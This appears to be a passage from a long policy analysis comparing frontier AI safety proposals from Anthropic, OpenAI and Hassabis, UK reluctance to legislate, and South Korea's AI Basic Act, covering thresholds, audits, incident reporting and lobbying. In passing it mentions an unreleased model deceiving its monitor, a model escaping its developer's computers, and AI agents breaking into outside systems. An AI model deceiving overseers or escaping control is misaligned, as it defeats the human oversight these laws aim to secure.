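Anthropic and OpenAI have each published proposals for a US law on frontier AI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has published a shorter plan. In 2025 Anthropic asked for little more than disclosure. By the summer of 2026 all three wanted outsiders to test the most capable models. They disagreed about who should be able to stop a release, and Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about what should happen to state law.

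### Anthropic's disclosure proposal of 2025

Anthropic published its first proposal on 7 July 2025, six days after the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) offered it as a model for state, federal or international law. The proposal would have covered only the largest developers, which lawmakers would identify by some combination of compute, cost, test results, revenue and research spending. Anthropic suggested cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

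Each of these companies would have to write a safety framework, called a "Secure Development Framework". It would explain how the company assesses and reduces the risk that a model helps to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acts autonomously in harmful ways its developer did not intend. The company would publish the framework, with redactions, and certify that it was following it. With each new model, it would also publish a system card, which summarises the tests, the results and the safeguards.

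The main prohibition was on lying about compliance, which would enforce the framework indirectly. A company that skipped a promised test could not truthfully certify that it was following its framework, so it would have to admit the failure or break the law. Anthropic argued that a clear ban on lying would also make existing whistleblower laws apply, because an employee would have something illegal to report. But the post proposed no penalty for a company that broke its framework and admitted it, whereas California's law penalises the breach itself.

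Anthropic's proposal did not require outside audits or incident reports. The company also opposed rigid government standards, arguing that methods of testing models become outdated within months. CSIS compared nine texts and found that only Anthropic's proposal lacked security measures. It called the omission surprising because model weights are so valuable to developers.

### OpenAI's blueprint

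OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. In it, OpenAI proposes that Congress turn the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national law. Companies would publish frameworks and model reports, secure their unreleased weights, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". Under that wording, a company that caught an unreleased model deceiving its monitor might not have to tell anyone, whereas the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act both cover some incidents of that kind.

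Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check compliance. Private assessors certified by CAISI would also periodically examine the companies' security, internal use of models, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. The assessors would report to CAISI, but OpenAI did not propose a standard that a developer would have to meet.

CAISI itself would test the most capable models before their public release, once it had enough expertise. It could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose CAISI has 30 days to test each model, needs all 30, and has staff to test only two models at a time. If three companies submit models on the same day, one can release its model untested. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a clause-by-clause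 review for the Institute for Security and Technology, suggested giving CAISI a limited extension instead. That would be a better rule, because companies are most likely to release models at the same time when competition is most intense.

On liability, OpenAI wrote only that the law should preserve accountability for severe harms and not provide "blanket safe harbors". Khan called this a stance rather than a standard, because it does not specify who could sue, what level of care a developer owes, or whether following the law would count in the developer's defence. The word "blanket" would also still allow a partial shield from liability. Supporters of SB 3444, the Illinois bill OpenAI had backed in April, could say that its shield was not blanket because a developer had to publish a protocol and avoid recklessness to qualify.

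### Anthropic's stricter version

Anthropic published a second proposal eight days after OpenAI's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why the company now wanted more than transparency. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form AI's dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them, whereas disclosure would produce evidence for better rules later. He wrote that the risks had since become clear, and gave Mythos as the main example.

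Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require a safety framework from developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, the European threshold, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This would cover a laboratory that develops such a model and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research and development but has no revenue. Neither the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER Act would require a framework from that laboratory.

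The safety framework would have to name the executive mainly responsible for it, which many of the texts that CSIS compared do not require. Every six months the company would publish a risk report on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The report should allow a reader to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information, which is much more demanding than California's requirement to describe an approach.

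An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, get access to the company's most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreement with the company's main claims. Anthropic also suggested that officials rate the evaluators and randomly assign the top-rated ones in high-stakes cases. This would address the problem of companies choosing lenient auditors, which both the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act leave unsolved. The new proposal also added the security duties missing from the 2025 version. It gave companies 15 days to report incidents, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act.

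Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of unsafe models. The framework is more tentative. It gives lawmakers several options and leaves room for them to start with a lighter approach. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing more models until the company corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

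One suggested safeguard against abuse would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act only if the company had neglected its reports or evaluation, the evaluation was inadequate, or the company or evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. A properly conducted but mistaken evaluation could therefore prevent the government from stopping a dangerous model, even if the government's own experts disagreed with the evaluation.

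### A standards body paid for by the industry

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal oversight. The industry would provide most of the funding. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier, so its rules could cover a small distilled model that a compute threshold would miss.

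Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. But his plan would not require safety frameworks. Companies would only be "encouraged" to publish technical details and maintain strong security.

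Peers' *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI both praised the idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was working on a memo too. Neither Microsoft nor Meta appears to have published a proposal as detailed as those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The software trade association BSA (2026) called in January for national legislation that would bring "clarity, consistency, and direction", a goal broad enough to fit almost any federal law.

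| | Anthropic, July 2025 | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 | Hassabis, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Largest developers; example cut-offs only | Large frontier developers; no figures | Above 10^25 operations, plus a revenue or spending test | Models above benchmark scores |
| Content of frameworks | Company chooses its methods | Risk tests, safeguards and release decisions | Methods for four risks, and a named executive | No framework required |
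| Outside check | None; company certifies itself | Yearly audit, certified assessors, CAISI tests | Evaluator who publishes a review | Tests by the standards body |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | Several options, including a ban | Yes, once tests become compulsory |
| Liability | Lying about compliance is illegal | No "blanket" safe harbour | Compliance gives no immunity | Not addressed |
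| State law | Offered as a model for states too | Overridden on the same risks | Overridden only by a strict federal law | Not addressed |

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most sharply on state law. OpenAI wants Congress to override state rules on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Khan warns that Congress could do so before the new system works, because the tests and assessors OpenAI's plan needs will take years to develop.

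Anthropic would allow federal law to preempt state law only if the federal law at least matched the strongest measures in Anthropic's proposal, and only for the specific functions that Congress took over. The July text of the FRONTIER Act seems to fail that test because it does not protect whistleblowers.

### Who borrowed from whom?

OpenAI openly borrowed from three state laws and wrote that they should be the foundation of a federal law. Anthropic cites SB 53 for its 2026 definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident also closely follows the state laws, including the exception for deception during a test designed to provoke it.

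It is harder to show that legislators borrowed from the companies. SB 53 became law less than three months after Anthropic's first proposal. It requires a published framework and a report on each new model, and it bans false statements about compliance, all of which Anthropic had suggested. CSIS notes that Anthropic meant its proposal to inform debates about such laws.

SB 1047 and the first Illinois bill both included a requirement for safety frameworks before Anthropic's proposal appeared, so the idea of requiring them by law cannot have come from that proposal. The frameworks began in industry, and CSIS describes the overall process as a "coevolution" between governments and companies.

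The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors also resemble the certified assessors OpenAI proposed, but the sponsors probably did not copy them, because the House draft already included them two days after OpenAI published its blueprint. The spending test added in July resembles one that Anthropic suggested in 2025 and again in June 2026, although Anthropic set the figure at $1 billion a year and made the test an alternative to the revenue test. The sponsors may have taken the idea from Anthropic. Anthropic's influence is clearer in Illinois, where the changes to SB 315 drew partly on its requests.

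### Do companies ask for rules they already follow?

Regulatory capture means rules meant to control an industry end up serving its leading firms. This could happen, for example, if companies get their existing practices written into law and avoid stricter requirements.

Anthropic's own account of the 2025 proposal supports that charge. The company said the required framework was similar to its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already taken similar approaches. Parts of the 2026 proposals would also require what companies were already doing. Anthropic's policy provided for risk reports by April 2026, two months before the company proposed requiring them from others. OpenAI, which wants compulsory testing by CAISI, already had a testing agreement with it, as did Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

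Anthropic had already argued that a law would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures they now make voluntarily. That would be useful, because companies under commercial pressure have reasons to publish less. Existing practice is also a workable starting point, because legislators know that companies can meet the requirement. But that does not justify requiring nothing more, because today's frameworks are vague and a law that copied them would be too.

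A better test of a company's motives is whether it supports rules stricter than its current practice. Anthropic's second proposal partly meets this test because it includes evaluators who can publish their criticism, fines that rise with global revenue and a possible ban on releases. OpenAI accepted compulsory audits but left every release decision to the developer. In July, Lehane also warned states against "policy creep" and highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. OpenAI's opposition to the outside evaluations in the Massachusetts bill is consistent with that warning, but it also protects the company from the most demanding state proposal.

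### Do the rules burden rivals?

The other form of regulatory capture would be rules that only the leading companies can afford to follow. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process. Startups and developers of open models would find the process much harder.

The companies answer that small firms are exempt. This is convincing for Anthropic's second proposal, because a firm with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending is not small. The cost would still fall unevenly among the firms it covers. If evaluations, reports and staff cost $10 million a year, they would equal 2 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.05 per cent for one earning $20 billion. This would put the smaller company at a disadvantage but would be unlikely to keep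 it out of the market.

OpenAI's blueprint is harder to judge because it gives no threshold. Khan compares its audits and tests to a "tollbooth" that a startup would reach as it entered the frontier tier. Whether these requirements are reasonable depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for the tests.

Some of the less prominent clauses could also help the companies that proposed them. OpenAI's proposal would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, which Khan warns could steer government contracts to a few established firms. Anthropic's would create channels for reporting unauthorised distillation of a company's models, which can spread dangerous abilities but also creates competitors. Both clauses have a good safety reason, so the commercial benefit does not make them bad policy, but it does give Congress a reason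 to consult people outside the companies about the details.

The most serious risk of regulatory capture probably comes from the tests, because a company that helps decide how to measure dangerous capabilities also helps decide when the law applies. OpenAI proposes that CAISI work with the companies to develop its methods for measuring recursive self-improvement, using data they supply. Hassabis proposes that the standards body consult the laboratories on its first tests, then later write its own and keep them secret so that developers can't train for them.

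Some company involvement is unavoidable because much of the expertise is inside the laboratories. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them, and leaving the final text to the public body. When company leaders offered the G7 governments a shared system of standards in 2026, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommended involving government and civil society and making the results enforceable.

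### What the companies paid for

Federal lobbying records show how much companies spent and on which subjects, but not which clauses they supported. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $1.97 million and $1.2 million in the second, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity among Anthropic's subjects that quarter, so the share spent on frontier safety rules is unknown.

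These sums are small compared with the almost $130 million that Washington lobbyists received for AI work in 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The companies with the most detailed public proposals are therefore not the ones that spend the most to influence Congress.

Two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, worked on AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

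Brockman's gifts did not come from OpenAI, whose blueprint calls for more regulation than the network does. But OpenAI and the network both want Congress to override state laws on frontier AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not use the money for elections, and that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Even with that condition, Anthropic's gift may free other donors' money for campaigns.

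The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, using campaign finance records, puts the total at $21.3 million. Leading the Future had accepted the RAISE Act after the governor weakened it, and opposed Bores largely because he supported the stricter version. Its opposition is better evidence of resistance to strict rules than anything in the published proposals, although it came from a network of donors and not OpenAI itself.

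Bores lost the primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats and lost its most expensive competitive race, in South Carolina. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The Leading the Future network still had just over $20 million after the vote, more than twice what it spent against Bores.

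## Why has the United Kingdom not legislated?

The United Kingdom has no law that requires a safety framework. The Labour Party promised binding rules for frontier developers before it won the 2024 election, but the government has never published a bill. In December 2026 ministers argued that the country could lose access to American models if it passed its own law, and that international agreement should come first.

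### The promise and the short bill

Labour's manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the July 2024 King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, the new Labour government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) calls this commitment somewhat more tentative.

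Ministers first planned to introduce a short bill within months of taking office. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that the bill would have required companies to hand over their large language models for testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had set up in 2023.

The bill as reported was quite different from a framework mandate. Officials would have learned what a model could do, but the company would not have had to publish anything or keep any promise about its safeguards. If a developer trained a model that could help a beginner make a pathogen, AISI's testers might have discovered that ability under the British bill. In California, the public would know what the developer had promised to do about such a model, but might not know that the model had the ability.

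By June 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had put the short bill aside in favour of a "comprehensive" one that would also cover copyright. The Guardian reported that this would delay legislation by at least a year. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, did not mention an AI bill. The Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) lists 37 bills and draft bills, so a shortage of parliamentary time can hardly be the main reason.

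### What the government offered in its place

The speech did include the Regulating for Growth Bill, which is meant to reduce "the burden of unnecessary regulation". According to SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), the bill provides for a regulatory sandbox, in which businesses try out products in real conditions under controls, usually with some of the normal rules relaxed. The government's briefing notes mention AI products as candidates. Both this bill and the short bill of 2024 involve testing, but a sandbox helps companies bring products to market, whereas AISI would have looked for dangers in the models behind them.

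A week after the speech, an MP asked what the government was doing to ensure AI was developed responsibly. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, cited AISI, the growing private AI assurance industry, and "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Under this last approach, the medical regulator deals with AI in medicine, the financial regulator with AI in banking, and so on. This works reasonably well for a faulty diagnostic tool, but no sector's regulator is responsible for a model that escapes from its developer's computers before anyone has bought it.

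The government's attitude changed somewhat after the summer of 2026, when AI agents built by American companies broke into outside systems. Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, gave Narayan a seat in the cabinet. On 12 October the government announced that it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security duties for essential services and their suppliers. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mentions reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, and protecting hospitals and utilities against loss of control. Narayan also told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, though they had no legal duty to comply.

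A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with the details left to later regulations and a consultation. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion article, that the clause is far broader and would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and penalise those that refused. On this reading, a developer could come under the bill indirectly, as a critical supplier, if an energy company used its model.

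If Smith is right, the amendment would revive much of the short bill of 2024, at least for cyber risks. It would still not be a framework mandate, because neither description includes a requirement for developers to publish or follow a safety framework. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on 24 November. Four days later, the article still described the bill as proposed legislation.

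### Proposals from Parliament

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has tried to legislate without the government. The first version of his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill passed the House of Lords in May 2024 but lapsed because of the general election. He reintroduced it in March 2025, and it had not become law when the parliamentary session ended in spring 2026. The bill would have created an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators. Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI would have needed a designated AI officer and would have had to let accredited third parties audit them. The bill would not have required safety frameworks. It had no compute threshold or special rules on catastrophic risk, so a high-street bank with a chatbot would have had much the same duties as OpenAI.

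Other members of both houses wanted rules only for the most powerful systems. By December 2025, more than 100 of them had backed a campaign for such rules by the nonprofit ControlAI. In September 2026, peers asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, including an "AI kill switch", as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

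The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most thorough case for a law in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The report found that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party. A framework law like Illinois's would address a good part of the list, and somewhat more than the short bill would, as far as the bill's contents are known.

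| Gap the committee found | Short bill of 2024, as reported | A law like Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | No | Partly; each developer sets its own thresholds |
| Legal right of access to models | Yes | No |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Partly, through AISI's tests | Partly, through a yearly compliance audit |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | No | Partly; the framework must cover internal use |
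| Safety evidence before release | Partly, if AISI tested in time | Partly; a report is due by the time of release |
| Compulsory incident reports | No | Yes |
| Power to stop a release | No | No |
| Safeguards for irreversible release, as with open weights | No | No special rule |
| Liability and redress | No | No right for victims to sue |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes |

The committee did not think any single measure would be enough, and suggested that the country might need a combination of targeted rules, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. That is a much larger undertaking than SB 53 or SB 315, and it may make delay easier, since a government can say that one part has to wait for another. Parliament could pass a framework law before the rest.

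### Copyright

When Kyle added copyright to the planned bill, he tied frontier safety to a much more bitter dispute over whether AI companies may train on books, music and pictures without permission. Few people on either side of that dispute object to testing whether models can help people make biological weapons, but a combined bill could not pass until ministers had settled both questions.

In autumn 2026 Narayan instead cited copyright as a reason no bill was needed. He said that British copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought the minister was overstating the position. Copyright law does not ban developing a model, because a developer can train on material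 it owns or has licensed. If it trains on other people's work without a licence, it risks a civil lawsuit from the owners.

The argument would fail even if Narayan were right about the law, because it concerns only where companies train their models. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the training of an image generator, but dropped that claim after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. People in Britain can use a model trained in Texas, and criminals can use it to steal from them.

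### Investment

Ministers also feared that regulation would make the country less attractive to AI companies, the Guardian reported in 2025. That worry is reasonable for a broad law, or one that could delay a release for months. But a company seems unlikely to cancel a British data centre because it has to publish a document that it already publishes in California.

The committee used the economic argument in favour of legislation. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and argued that people will not adopt AI on that scale unless they trust it. Trust probably does matter, but the committee's summary includes no estimate of how much a safety law would increase it. Neither side has shown that a narrow framework law would have a large economic effect.

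### Washington and AISI's access

The remaining two explanations, alignment with the United States and AISI's reliance on goodwill, are hard to separate. The Guardian reported in 2025 that ministers had held back the short bill to align with the Trump administration. AISI has no legal right to see a model. Narayan told MPs in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 frontier models, all with the companies' cooperation (Hansard, 2025). In December 2026 officials feared that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created, according to a Guardian report cited in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026).

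That access depended on the US government as well as on the companies. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models. Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that AISI had resumed its tests by October, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office credits the new evaluations to work with developers and the US government.

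The committee's supporters can cite this episode as evidence of how little a voluntary arrangement guarantees. Opponents can point out that a British right of access would not have helped much, because Parliament cannot make an American company disobey its own government. It could only have barred the company from selling the model in Britain. The access was also worth protecting, since AISI's work has produced information that a published framework would not. For example, Constantin reports that two OpenAI systems broke the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours.

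In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) makes a historical case for putting expertise before law. Narayan notes that Parliament's early laws on child labour achieved little until 1833, when the state created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts. But the example supports having both the experts and the law, because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, while AISI's experts have to be invited.

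### Would a law drive the models away?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the fullest statement of the government's position on 6 December 2026. He rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release and said that no country could pass such a law alone. He told the BBC that Britain risked losing access to frontier models if it legislated. He thought that having rules but no companies to regulate would be as bad as having many companies and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that dealing with the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law. He preferred the existing oversight by sector, according to *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026).

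Some evidence supports the concern about access. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith attributes the British delays to regulatory friction, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial reasons must account for them. The EU has such a law, and its rate was four percentage points higher, though European privacy and competition rules may explain part of that difference. The figures therefore suggest that a British law would delay a few releases, and give little reason to expect a general withdrawal.

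The risk also depends on what the law requires. Compulsory testing before release can delay a launch, and it requires a company to hand a valuable model to a foreign government. A framework mandate does neither, and a British version could accept the document developers already publish for California. Reynolds's argument is serious against the bill Labour planned in 2024 but weak against a law like SB 53.

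Britain does have AI companies to regulate, including Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American. Constantin reports that Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. American states do much the same with smaller markets: Illinois has fewer than 13 million people, compared with nearly 70 million in the UK. The comparison is imperfect because an American company can leave a foreign market more easily than part of its own, and because the two best-known developers had supported the Illinois bill. Britain would do well to get similar support before legislating.

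### The G20 route

A week earlier, Burnham had sounded more worried than Reynolds. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AISI had just written to him. The institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI on its current course could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

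He then proposed four principles, which Byrne (2026) transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and AI for good. The transparency principle would require developers to disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly. Under independent verification, outside experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, would check whether developers were managing the risks effectively. If these two principles were written into a statute, it would come close to the Illinois law and in some respects go beyond it, since the Illinois auditor checks only compliance.

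Burnham presented them instead as the start of a conversation at the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants common international standards before it introduces a dedicated law at home. The G20 cannot legislate, and its members include the United States and China, so the most likely result is another set of promises like those companies made in Seoul in 2024. Such an agreement could still help if it gave ministers a text to enact and some protection against the charge that Britain was acting alone.

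Waiting for it makes a British framework mandate unlikely before late 2027. The government normally answers a select committee within two months, so its reply on the ten gaps is due in January. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", and the reply should show whether ministers think any of the gaps requires legislation.

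## Which Asian laws impose binding safety duties on developers?

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the most powerful models to manage the models' risks and report the results to a ministry, but it does not require them to publish a safety framework. China and Vietnam also have binding rules for AI companies, mostly aimed at harms other than catastrophes.

The National Assembly passed the Korean act on 26 December 2024, after a subcommittee merged many competing bills into one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. It took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the AI industry, and most of its restrictions concern how people use AI. For example, it requires labels on AI-generated content and has special rules for "high-impact" AI. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and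 Establishment of Trust* (2025), this category covers systems used in areas such as health care, nuclear safety, hiring and lending. A separate provision, Article 32, covers frontier models. Its title in the Ministry of Science and ICT's official English table of contents (2026) is "Obligation to ensure AI safety".

### Three conditions for coverage

The act left the threshold to a decree, which the president signed the day before the law took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. Article 32 applies only if an AI system meets all three of the decree's conditions:

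- its training took at least 10^26 operations in total
- it uses the most advanced AI technology
- it could have a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights

The first condition matches the usual American threshold. The act has no revenue test, so a young company with a powerful model and few customers could have the same duties as OpenAI. But the act defines a developer as someone who "develops and provides" AI, as worded in Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. A laboratory that uses its best model only internally may therefore fall outside Article 32 until it offers the model to someone else.

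The act covers foreign developers whose AI affects the Korean market or Korean users. Those without an office in the country must appoint a local representative once they pass 1 trillion won in total annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily Korean users. The representative's tasks include filing the results that Article 32 requires.

It is uncertain whether any model meets all three conditions yet. Epoch AI's estimates of May 2026 put three American models above 10^26 operations, which meets only the first condition. A model can also stop meeting the second condition as it ages. Grok 3 was near the frontier when xAI launched it in early 2025 but is now well behind, so xAI could argue that it no longer uses the most advanced technology. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the most likely to qualify, though their developers would have to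 know their own compute figures to be sure. Article 32 does not require developers to announce that a model qualifies, so the public might not find out.

### Managing risk across a model's life

Article 32 requires the developers it covers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, and to set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must then send the results to the science minister. The act and decree give little more detail.

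On the day South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect, the Ministry of Science and ICT released guidelines detailing the act's safety duties. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* describes them as a reference document to help companies comply. They are not binding, but they show what the ministry expects. Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* sets out the steps.

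The developer first looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and misuse. It draws on research, past incidents and red-team tests, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and updates the documentation every quarter. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams then judges how severe, likely, frequent and manageable each risk is. The company ranks the risks and chooses a remedy for each, with a stricter approval process for more serious risks. Finally, it repeats the assessment to see whether the remedies worked.

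The developer must file its documentation with the ministry within three months of determining whether a system meets the conditions. It must file again within a month if a modification increases the risk or it discovers a new one. Because the first deadline runs from the developer's determination rather than the model's release, the ministry may receive the documentation after the public has been using the model for weeks.

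A draft notice that the ministry put out for comment in the summer of 2026 would require companies to report a safety incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A developer that reported an incident on 2 March, for example, would owe an account of its first response by 9 March and a final report by 17 March, covering the cause, the damage and how it will prevent a repeat.

### Compared with a framework mandate

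Article 32 and the Illinois act use the same compute figure and cover many of the same activities, but they impose different duties.

| | Illinois SB 315 | South Korea, Article 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | At least 10^26 operations, most advanced technology, and broad and serious potential effects |
| What the developer writes | A framework on ten subjects | Results of its risk work and an account of its risk management system |
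| Who reads it | The public, with redactions | The ministry |
| What the developer must follow | Its own framework | The statutory duty to reduce risk |
| Outside check | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Ministry investigations; no outside auditor required |
| Incident reports | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, with later reports after 7 and 15 days, under the guidelines and draft notice |
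| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won (about $21,000) for ignoring an order |

The act requires companies with high-impact AI, but not frontier developers, to publish a document about their safeguards. For example, a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications must post the main points of its risk management plan and the name of the person in charge on its website or at its premises. A frontier developer only has to send its results to the minister, even if its model might help someone make a pathogen.

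Koreans can still read the frameworks that OpenAI or Anthropic must publish in California, so the loss matters more for models from a Korean developer that does no business in California, New York or Illinois.

South Korea's Article 32 does not require a developer to follow its own framework, because there is no published framework to follow. It requires the developer to reduce the actual risks. The hypothetical developer from the discussion of audits, whose only biological test was a 200-question quiz, would comply with the Illinois law. In South Korea, the ministry could decide that the company had failed to assess a foreseeable risk, because the quiz did not test what the model could do with a search tool. The company that ran only nine of its ten promised tests would breach the Illinois law, but the Korean ministry might reasonably find that it had managed its risks well.

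The Korean rule is similar in this respect to the duty of care that US senators discussed in September. The Korean rule would be easier to enforce if developers published their safety frameworks, because researchers and rival companies could then point out missing tests, which the ministry now has to find on its own.

The Korean definition of risk also extends well beyond catastrophes. It includes threats to fundamental rights, and the guidelines count bias as a risk and the exposure of personal data as a possible safety incident. No American framework law covers either. Article 32 doesn't specify a number of deaths or list any weapons. It covers catastrophes only as the worst of many harms, and a developer could devote most of its effort to the milder ones.

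### A small fine, for ignoring an order

A company that breaks Article 32 can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to comply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ministry may first investigate, which can include inspecting the site and demanding data. If it finds a violation, it can order the company to stop and correct it. The maximum fine for disobeying the order is 30 million won, about a fiftieth of the Illinois maximum for a first violation. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.004 per cent of revenue.

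No large developer would change its plans to avoid such a sum. The order is a more serious threat, because a company that ignored it would be openly defying the government of a large market. The ministry could order a developer to run a missing test or add a safeguard, which no attorney general can do directly under the American state laws. It is unclear how far these orders could go. The power to make a developer stop offering a model until it reduces a particular risk would be a strong one, and a company would surely challenge its use.

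The Ministry of Science and ICT is hardly using any of these powers for now. It promised a grace period of at least one year for fines, and Shin & Kim reports that this also covers investigations and any resulting orders. The exceptions are cases with serious social consequences, such as deaths or human rights violations. Eichen warns companies not to treat the year as an exemption, since the duties already apply and the ministry keeps its legal authority. The grace period can end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest.

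### Who answers for a modified model?

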